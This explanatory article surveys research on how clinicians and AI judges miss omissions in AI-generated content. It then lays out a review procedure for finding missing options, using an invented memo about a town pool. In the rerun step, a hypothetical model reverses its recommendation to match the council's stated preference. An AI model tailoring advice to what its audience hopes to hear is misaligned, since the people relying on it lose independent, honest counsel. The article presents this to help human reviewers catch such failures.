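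Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than that description suggests, making 41% of the necessary increase, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

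Some students may have counted a faulty starter as a battery problem, which would exaggerate the effect. They may also have assumed, reasonably, that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. The second explanation would make the result more relevant to professional work, because people who read a recommendation tend to assume the same about its author. However, participants only had to estimate how much was missing, whereas a reviewer has to name what is missing.

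### Professionals checking AI output

Several trials with clinicians tested how they respond to wrong content, but not to omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the result does not depend on any real model's accuracy.

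Explanations and citations don't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions and could change their answers after seeing an answer with citations from a system built on Llama 4 Scout (2025). None of the model's errors were planted.

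The system raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician had first answered correctly and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who had been persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Physicians also can't find an omission by checking citations, because an option that the answer never mentions has no citation.

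Oversight sometimes works well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified such statements, and the combination of cardiologist and AMIE produced fewer errors overall. This result also concerns wrong content rather than omissions.

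A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) also tested whether reviewers notice missing content. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before sending it. Four of the drafts contained planted faults. At least 13 of the 20 missed each fault, the average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one caught all four. OwnYourAI's *Leveraging AI in Patient Portal Messaging*, a vendor's summary, lists two of the faults as wrong statements and two as omissions. One draft omitted the risk of a blood clot, and the other omitted the risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

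*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is weak evidence against the idea that omissions are harder to catch, because 20 physicians with two faults of each kind had only 40 chances to catch an omission and 40 to catch an error. The true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The physicians also had the patient's message, and the symptoms in it could remind them of a missing risk. The clinic manager's request contains nothing to remind a reviewer of an option nobody has thought of.

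Even if reviewers caught omissions and other errors at the same rate, most of the errors they missed could still be omissions, because drafts may contain more of them. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 written comments on AI summaries of patients' records in real use. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing information more often than invented information. Physicians therefore notice some omissions without prompting, but their comments can't show how many they missed.

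### Finding deleted lines

If people miss omissions, another AI system might catch them. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on a simple version of this task. They deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. Each model saw both the original and the shortened version and had to list what was missing. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed deletions and false reports.

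| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning (2025) | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (2025) | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, three models scored about 99.5 at finding them. The same three scored between 30.2 and 73.5 at finding deleted lines.

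Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, which lets a model give some parts of a text more weight than others as it writes. A deleted line leaves nothing in the shortened text to give weight to. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where each gap is. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone using them to check a memo that lacks a single option.

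These scores are from spring 2025, and a later one is much higher. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, an online results table, lists a May 2026 method in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) writes code to do the task. The method scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and 44.7 on code changes. An old model can thus nearly solve two of the three tasks by writing a program that compares the texts, without having to detect omissions as it reads.

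A program can find deleted lines by comparing a text with its original, but the clinic's draft has no original. To find a missing option, a critic first has to work out what a complete list would contain, and the drafting model has already failed at that task. A fresh list from the same model is likely to have the same gap. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the original makes their test easier than most real uses.

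### AI critics without a complete original

Fox and colleagues tested a task of intermediate difficulty. An AI judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it, but did not see a complete version of the note. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one in which a single fact was removed, added or altered. The researchers measured how often the judge scored the correct note higher, which would be 50% by chance.

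Across eight designs of a judge based on a GPT model, the note with an added or altered fact scored lower than the correct note 79% to 94% of the time. The note with an omission scored lower 50% to 63% of the time. In real use, a judge is given only one note and has to decide whether to flag it. The best of the designs that gave numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the correct ones, so its flags were nearly useless for detecting omissions.

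These judges answered without a reasoning step, so the results may understate what current models can do. A Gemini-based judge flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the correct ones, though it too was much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct ones. The method replaces one open question, whether anything is missing, with a specific question about each fact. But it needs a source that contains the missing fact, so it can't show whether a draft has considered every way to shorten a clinic's waits, because no transcript lists them all.

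An incomplete checklist can also backfire. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI judges whether answers cited technical internet documents that newer ones had replaced. The researchers tested each judge twice, once with the texts of the documents alone and once with a record of replacements from which they had removed the relevant entry. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

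| Judge | Texts alone | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 13 | 0 |

The judges caught nearly every outdated citation when the record was correct, but when an entry was missing, they apparently took its absence as evidence that the document was still in force. The students responded similarly to the shortened diagram. The experiment tested wrong citations rather than missing options, so it does not show how often an AI critic would overlook reminder calls. It does suggest that giving a critic a standard list of options could make it less likely to look beyond the list.

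Critics that look for omissions may suggest too many additions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, a 72-billion-parameter model proposed an average of 5.46 wrong additions per test item.

### Removing the best option on purpose

A direct test would start with real decisions for which specialists have already listed and rated the options. A late-2026 model would draft a memo on each, and the researchers would keep the memos that included the top-rated option. They would prepare three versions of each memo: one unchanged, one without the top-rated option, and one with a factual error that made that option look worse than another. Professionals would each review one version and make any changes they thought necessary. Another group would receive only the original request and list their own options.

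The main result would be the share of reviewers who added the missing option. Comparing it with the share who caught the factual error would show whether omissions are harder to catch. Comparing reviewers with the group that saw no draft would show whether reading the draft narrows people's thinking. Suppose 30% of managers think of reminder calls when they start from the request, but only 10% of reviewers add them to the draft. Reading the draft would then have cut the clinic's chance of finding the option by two-thirds. If 30% of reviewers added them, reading the draft would not have reduced that chance, and the remaining failures would reflect gaps in people's own lists.

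The memos would need careful editing. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by a panel of models. Most of the others failed because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. A memo that still mentioned the cost of missed appointments would similarly hint at reminder calls. The test would also have to be much larger than the one by Biro and colleagues, because reliably distinguishing a 33% catch rate from a 20% one takes roughly 180 independent reviews of each version. The researchers should also count unnecessary additions, because a reviewer who adds 20 options to every memo will sometimes restore the best one by luck.

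If most reviewers restored the best option when a draft left it out, those who want AI to propose options and people to choose among them would have good evidence that human approval protects against poor coverage. If few did, approval would offer little protection, however well reviewers judged the options they were shown.

The trial by Biro and colleagues comes close to this design, but the researchers removed risk warnings rather than alternatives. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes another close design, in which ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits, with a list of diagnoses and orders for each visit. The list came from one of two AI models or from clinicians' actual decisions, and the reviewers did not know which. They marked every item they disagreed with and named any diagnosis or order that was missing. Looking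 for omissions is the right task, but the researchers had not removed a known item from the lists, so they could not count the omissions that reviewers overlooked.

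## How to find omitted alternatives in an AI-drafted recommendation

Reading a draft more carefully does little to help a reviewer find an option it omits. The reviewer has to start from something other than the draft, such as the client's question, the client's objectives or another person's ideas. Experiments on people support some of the five steps below, while others rest on official practice or simple logic. None of those experiments used AI-written drafts, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

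An invented memo shows how the steps work. A town's recreation manager told a language model that the roof of the indoor pool was failing, asked whether to replace the building, and received this draft:

> The town should build a new indoor pool on the present site for $9 million. Engineers expect the old roof to last two more winters. We compared a new building with a $2 million roof repair and with closing the pool. Repair would leave an aging building with high heating bills. Closure would end swimming lessons for 1,400 children a year. A new pool offers the best long-term value and will attract more visitors.

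A reviewer in the town's finance office has an afternoon to check the memo before the council votes.

### Write a list before reading the draft

The reviewer should use the manager's request to think of alternatives before reading the memo, because ideas people have just read tend to steer what they think of next. Keeney (2021) advises decision makers to do their own thinking before asking for suggestions. In groups, Keeney has everyone list alternatives separately before they meet, since one speaker's ideas can anchor the listeners. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result.

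The question may need rewriting first. Keeney warns against questions of the form "decide whether to do something", because they don't show what the other choices are. In one of Keeney's examples, a company's expensive product lost customers in a recession, and the manager considered only ways to cut its cost. Sales steadied for six months, then fell again as loyal customers noticed the lower quality, and the product failed. Asking how to make the product more profitable would have allowed for advertising, better quality or even a higher price. For the pool, the question changes from "whether to replace the building" to "how residents can keep swimming at a cost the town can afford".

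After 15 minutes, the reviewer has six options: a new pool, a roof repair, closure, a smaller pool, a lease to a private operator, and a pool inside a sports center that the town already plans to build. That is twice as many as the memo has, but the list is probably still far from complete.

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important personal decisions. In the first, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives. Keeney's later article appears to describe the same study, in which more than 200 students in Germany listed ways to get more out of a coming internship. They then ticked the ones they would find useful on a master list of 31 and ranked all their options by how likely they were to use them.

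On average, the students had thought of 6.66 options themselves and ticked another 11.27, so they had come up with about 37% of the total. They had also thought of 37% of their top five options (1.86 on average), and only 44% had thought of the option they later ranked first. If good options came to mind first, the students would have thought of well over 37% of their top five. Siebert and Keeney likewise found that the overlooked alternatives were as good on average as the ones people identified. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a missing alternative is minor.

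As in the studies of objectives, the printed list may have inflated the number of missed options. But the study couldn't count useful options that neither the students nor the researchers had thought of.

### Take each objective alone

Siebert and Keeney's other four studies tested a remedy, prompting people with objectives while they thought up alternatives. The prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives. The gains were highly statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but significance does not measure their size.

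To apply this, the reviewer lists what the town wants and asks, for each objective in turn, what would serve it best if nothing else mattered. Keeney suggests then doing the same for pairs of objectives and larger groups, and finally combining parts of the alternatives already found.

*The Effects of Elicitation Aids, Knowledge, and Problem Content on Option Quantity and Quality* (Butler and Scherer, 1997) offers some support for considering the objectives one at a time. On a problem about sexual harassment, people produced more options when they saw two conflicting objectives one at a time than when they saw both together or neither. On a problem about employees' pay, people who saw one objective at a time produced more high-quality options than those who saw none. What people knew about the problem also strongly affected both the number and the quality of their options.

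This step is worthwhile for experienced reviewers too. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that objectives improved people's alternatives regardless of experience. Part of the improvement came from considering more objectives while creating the alternatives.

Keeney describes a workshop on evacuating large buildings, held after the 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center. More than 30 specialists first listed 221 alternatives unaided. They then wrote down their objectives, which the organizers condensed into 19, and used these to produce another 179 alternatives. Small groups rated 37 of the later alternatives and found that some of the most useful and feasible were new to them. No comparison group continued listing alternatives without objectives, so the extra time may explain some of the 179.

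The same principle can guide software. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes a method in which analysts interview the people affected, arrange their objectives from broad to specific, and assign a measurable attribute to each of the most specific ones. An algorithm then uses those attributes to generate alternatives. The method needs a mathematical model of the decision, which a town is unlikely to have for its pool.

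If teaching children to swim were the only objective, the town could rent hours at the high school's pool, put a portable pool in school gyms, or bus children to a pool in the next town. These ideas bring the reviewer's list to nine. They are easy to miss when the request is about a building.

This step takes about five minutes per objective, but it can't find options that serve an unlisted objective. People often leave out important objectives, as Bond and colleagues found with MBA students. To find the missing ones, Keeney suggests imagining a perfect alternative and a terrible one, and asking which consequences would cause regret. For example, a town might regret leaving people with arthritis without warm water to exercise in, a concern that appears in neither the memo nor the request.

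### Check the standard omissions

Official manuals list options that every analysis should include. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tells analysts in *Phase: Identify alternatives* to include the status quo, because without it they have no benchmark. The British government's manual on appraising public spending, *The Green Book (2026)*, calls this "business as usual" and keeps it on the shortlist even when it fails to meet the objectives. It also calls for a "do minimum" option that only just meets them, to show whether anything more expensive is worth the money.

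The table adapts these requirements into five checks, with delay added.

| Check | What to ask | At the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | What happens if current arrangements continue? | The town runs the old pool for two more winters |
| Delay | What could the town learn by waiting, and what would waiting cost? | The next town decides in spring whether to build a larger pool |
| Smaller trial | Can the town test part of the idea cheaply? | The town holds one term of lessons at the high school |
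| Combination | Would joining two options remove the objection to one of them? | The town repairs the roof and insulates the building |
| Outside the usual remit | Could another organization do this? | The school district runs the lessons |

Circumstances can change even if an organization continues as usual. The UK government's manual asks analysts to predict how people and organizations will respond if the proposal does not go ahead. For instance, some swimmers might move to the next town's pool, which would reduce income and crowding.

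Delay can be the best option when important information is on its way. Suppose a new pool is worth $3 million more than a repair if the next town doesn't build, but $3 million less if it does, and the chances are even. Building now then has no advantage over repairing on average. If waiting until spring costs $0.3 million, the town can build only when the neighbor does not, for an average gain over repairing now of

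0.5 × $3 million − $0.3 million = $1.2 million

The engineers give the roof two more winters, so the town has time to wait. The memo includes that fact but doesn't use it.

The model rejected repair partly because of high heating bills, which the table's combination of repair and insulation might lower. GAO wants alternatives to be mutually exclusive, so the reviewer should enter "repair and insulate" as a separate option rather than add insulation to the existing repair option.

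The UK government recommends using the options framework filter to build combinations systematically. In a workshop, analysts and other participants consider five categories in turn: the scope of the service, the solution, who delivers it, how fast to introduce it, and how to fund it. They rate the choices in each category, discard the unworkable ones, and combine the rest. In the manual's example of a road program, the remaining choices could form 36 combinations, not counting business as usual.

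However, the participants judge each category given the best choices from earlier categories. If they have already settled on a pool open to everyone all day, renting a few hours at the high school will look like a poor solution, even if combining lessons there with a cheaper public service would be a good one. Reviewers should therefore try some combinations that don't build on the earlier choices.

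The checks take about ten minutes and add three options to the reviewer's list, bringing it to 12: running the old pool as it is, waiting for the next town's decision, and repairing with insulation. The trial and the school district's involvement are ways of carrying out an option already on the list. These checks should come after the free search, because a ready-made list can discourage people from looking beyond it.

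### Estimate what nobody has listed

The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also be applied to lists of options. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose N relevant options exist, one person lists *n₁* of them, and another independently lists *n₂*. If *m* options appear on both lists, the first person's share of the second list should be about the same as their share of all the options, so

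m / n₂ = n₁ / N

which gives

N = n₁n₂ / m

The reviewer asks a colleague in the parks department, who hasn't seen the memo, for a separate list. The colleague names ten options, six of which are among the reviewer's 12. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 options. The two have named 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different options, so about four are probably missing from both lists. If missing options are as good as listed ones, as in Siebert and Keeney's study, there is about a one in five chance that the best of the 20 is still missing.

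The estimate is sensitive to how the reviewer matches the lists. For example, the reviewer must decide whether the colleague's "evening swimming at the high school" is the same option as their own "lessons at the high school". The table shows how much that decision can change the estimate.

| Two lists, of 12 and 10 options | Shared options | Estimated total | Options seen | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
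| Two people, strict matching | 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Two people, original matching | 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Two people, loose matching | 7 | 17.1 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Two similar language models | 9 | 13.3 | 13 | 0.3 |

The last row shows a more serious failure. Two similar models share nine options, so the formula estimates 13.3 options in total. The models have already listed 13, so the estimate wrongly suggests that almost nothing is missing. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but similar models tend to start from the same popular ideas, so their lists can overlap heavily even when many options are missing.

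The estimate can also be too low when the lists come from two people who have never spoken. Suppose there are ten obvious options and ten obscure ones, and each person has a 90% chance of thinking of each obvious option and a 10% chance of thinking of each obscure one. On average, each list will have ten options, and the lists will share 8.2. The formula gives a total of about 12.2. The two people have listed 11.8 options between them, so the search looks nearly complete. But 8.2 options are missing, and almost all of them are obscure.

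Software engineers have tested the method on defects. Several inspectors read the same document, and the overlap between their reports gives an estimate of how many defects remain. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the idea from biology to software design. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, which is discouraging for a reviewer with one colleague. It also found that the estimates were substantially too low.

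*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) also reports estimates that were too low, because inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. A correction based partly on experience improved the estimates, but a town that replaces a pool once in 40 years has little experience to draw on. Chun's *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) addresses correlated detection, but with only two lists, the counts alone can't show how much of the overlap comes from correlation.

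All of this research concerns defects. Options are harder to count because people can disagree about whether, for example, a slightly smaller pool is a separate option. It is therefore safest to treat a large estimate of missing options as a reason to keep looking, but not to treat a small one as a reason to stop. Even a large estimate can mislead if the two people have very different backgrounds. An accountant and a swimming coach might share only two options, and the formula would then put the total at an implausible 60.

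The colleague needs about 20 minutes for this step, and the reviewer needs another 10 to match the lists. If time is short, the reviewer can skip the arithmetic but should still get the colleague's list, because it adds four actual options. Asking a third person with a different job, such as a school principal, would probably help more than refining the estimate.

### Rerun the request and argue for the rejected options

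The last step tests how much the recommendation depends on the way the manager asked for it. The reviewer first runs the original request three times, each in a new conversation, to see how much the answer varies by itself. The reviewer then changes one thing at a time and runs each version three times:

- The wording: "the roof will fail after two more winters" replaces "the roof will last two more winters".
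- The order: closure comes first and the new building last.
- The stated preference: the council hopes to avoid new construction.

Suppose the model recommends a new pool in all three original runs and in all three with the new wording. With the order reversed, it recommends a new pool twice and repair once. When the request mentions the council's preference, it recommends repair all three times.

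The single change after reordering could easily be chance, but the complete reversal is harder to attribute to chance. Even if the model were equally likely to choose either option, it would give three answers one way and then three the other way only about 3% of the time. The reversal suggests that the model is following the council's preference, so the council shouldn't treat the model's agreement as independent support.

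A council's dislike of construction may reflect a real concern about debt or disruption, so the reversal does not prove that the model made a mistake. It also does not show that repair is better. The manager should find out what the council's concern is and include it among the objectives.

Advice that stays the same when the request is rerun may still be bad. Rerunning the request with the same three options also can't reveal a fourth, so the reviewer should ask the model at least once to suggest other options. The most useful rerun adds the options found in the earlier steps. If the model then recommends "repair and insulate" over a new pool, its first recommendation depended on an incomplete list.

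The reviewer should also ask for the strongest case for each rejected option and check the facts and assumptions it brings up. A case for closure might include the claim that the high school's pool is empty after four o'clock, which the reviewer can check with a phone call. A case for repair might include an estimate of the savings from insulation, which a contractor can confirm or correct. The reviewer should give little weight to how persuasive each case sounds, because the models Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue almost equally well for either side of a question.

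US intelligence analysts follow a similar rule for assumptions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015). The directive requires analysts to state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. The pool memo assumes that a new building will attract more visitors. The reviewer can test whether the recommendation depends on this assumption by rerunning the request and stating that visitor numbers will stay the same.

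A dozen runs cost little, but reading and comparing them takes about 45 minutes. With the earlier steps, the review takes roughly two and a half hours of staff time, including the colleague's, which comes to $200 at $80 an hour. If the review has a 5% chance of finding a better option, it pays for itself when that option is worth over $4,000 more than the recommended one. It is clearly worthwhile for a $9 million pool, but not for a small purchase such as a vending machine.

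### Comparison with official requirements

The March 2020 edition of GAO's cost guide lists 22 good practices for analyzing alternatives in *Appendix XI*, replacing an earlier list of 24. Leotta (2025) still lists that edition in *Look at Recent GAO Audits*. In *AOA Process Reliability Assessment*, GAO groups the practices under four qualities of a sound analysis: well documented, comprehensive, unbiased and credible.

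| Review step | GAO | UK government | ODNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own list first | Define the need without a particular solution in mind | Set objectives before generating options, preferably as outcomes | Consider other perspectives and contrary information |
| One objective at a time | No equivalent, but analysts set the selection criteria in advance | No equivalent, but analysts test every option against the objectives | No equivalent |
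| Standard omissions | Status quo | Business as usual, do minimum, pilots, phasing and other providers | No equivalent |
| Estimate of missing options | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Reruns and rejected options | Sensitivity analysis, independent review and reasons for dropping options | Sensitivity analysis and reasons for dropping options | Key assumptions, rival explanations and signs that would change the judgment |

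In the intelligence directive, the alternatives in "analysis of alternatives" are competing explanations of events or possible futures, rather than courses of action. Considering other explanations can still help a reviewer find options. For example, the memo implies that people stay away from the pool because the building is old. If they stay away because it closes at six o'clock, the list of options should include longer hours.

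Both GAO and the UK government require analysts to record which options they rejected and why. A reviewer should require the same of an AI draft, because the record shows whether the model rejected an option or never mentioned it. However, the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the choice.

An analysis can also follow the format while considering few distinct alternatives. The UK government's manual suggests a shortlist of about five options: business as usual, the minimum, a preferred option, and a more and a less ambitious version of the preferred option. For the pool, a model could fill most of those places with larger and smaller new buildings. The manual allows options that differ in kind, but these would come from the longlist, which it warns analysts are often tempted to skip.

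Audits show that people fall short of these standards too. In its 2009 report *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO found that many of the military analyses it reviewed did not effectively consider a broad range of alternatives. It later judged a 2014 analysis of an amphibious vehicle for the US Marines reliable overall. That analysis fully met 15 of the 22 practices but did not list all its assumptions.

Directive 203 doesn't mention AI, and neither the UK government's chapter on generating options nor GAO's 22 practices set special rules for AI-written drafts. Their general rules still apply, including GAO's requirement that reviewers come from an organization independent of both the customer and the decision maker. A second model from another company may overlook the same alternatives as the first, even though it would seem to meet this requirement.

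After the review, the town's memo might read as follows:

> The town should wait for the neighboring town's decision in spring before choosing between building a new pool and repairing the old one. Meanwhile, it should try one term of swimming lessons at the high school. We considered 16 options and shortlisted five, including running the old pool as it is. An appendix gives our reasons for dropping the others. We assume that the roof will last another winter. If this fall's inspection shows that it won't, the town should close the pool until it has repaired and insulated the roof.
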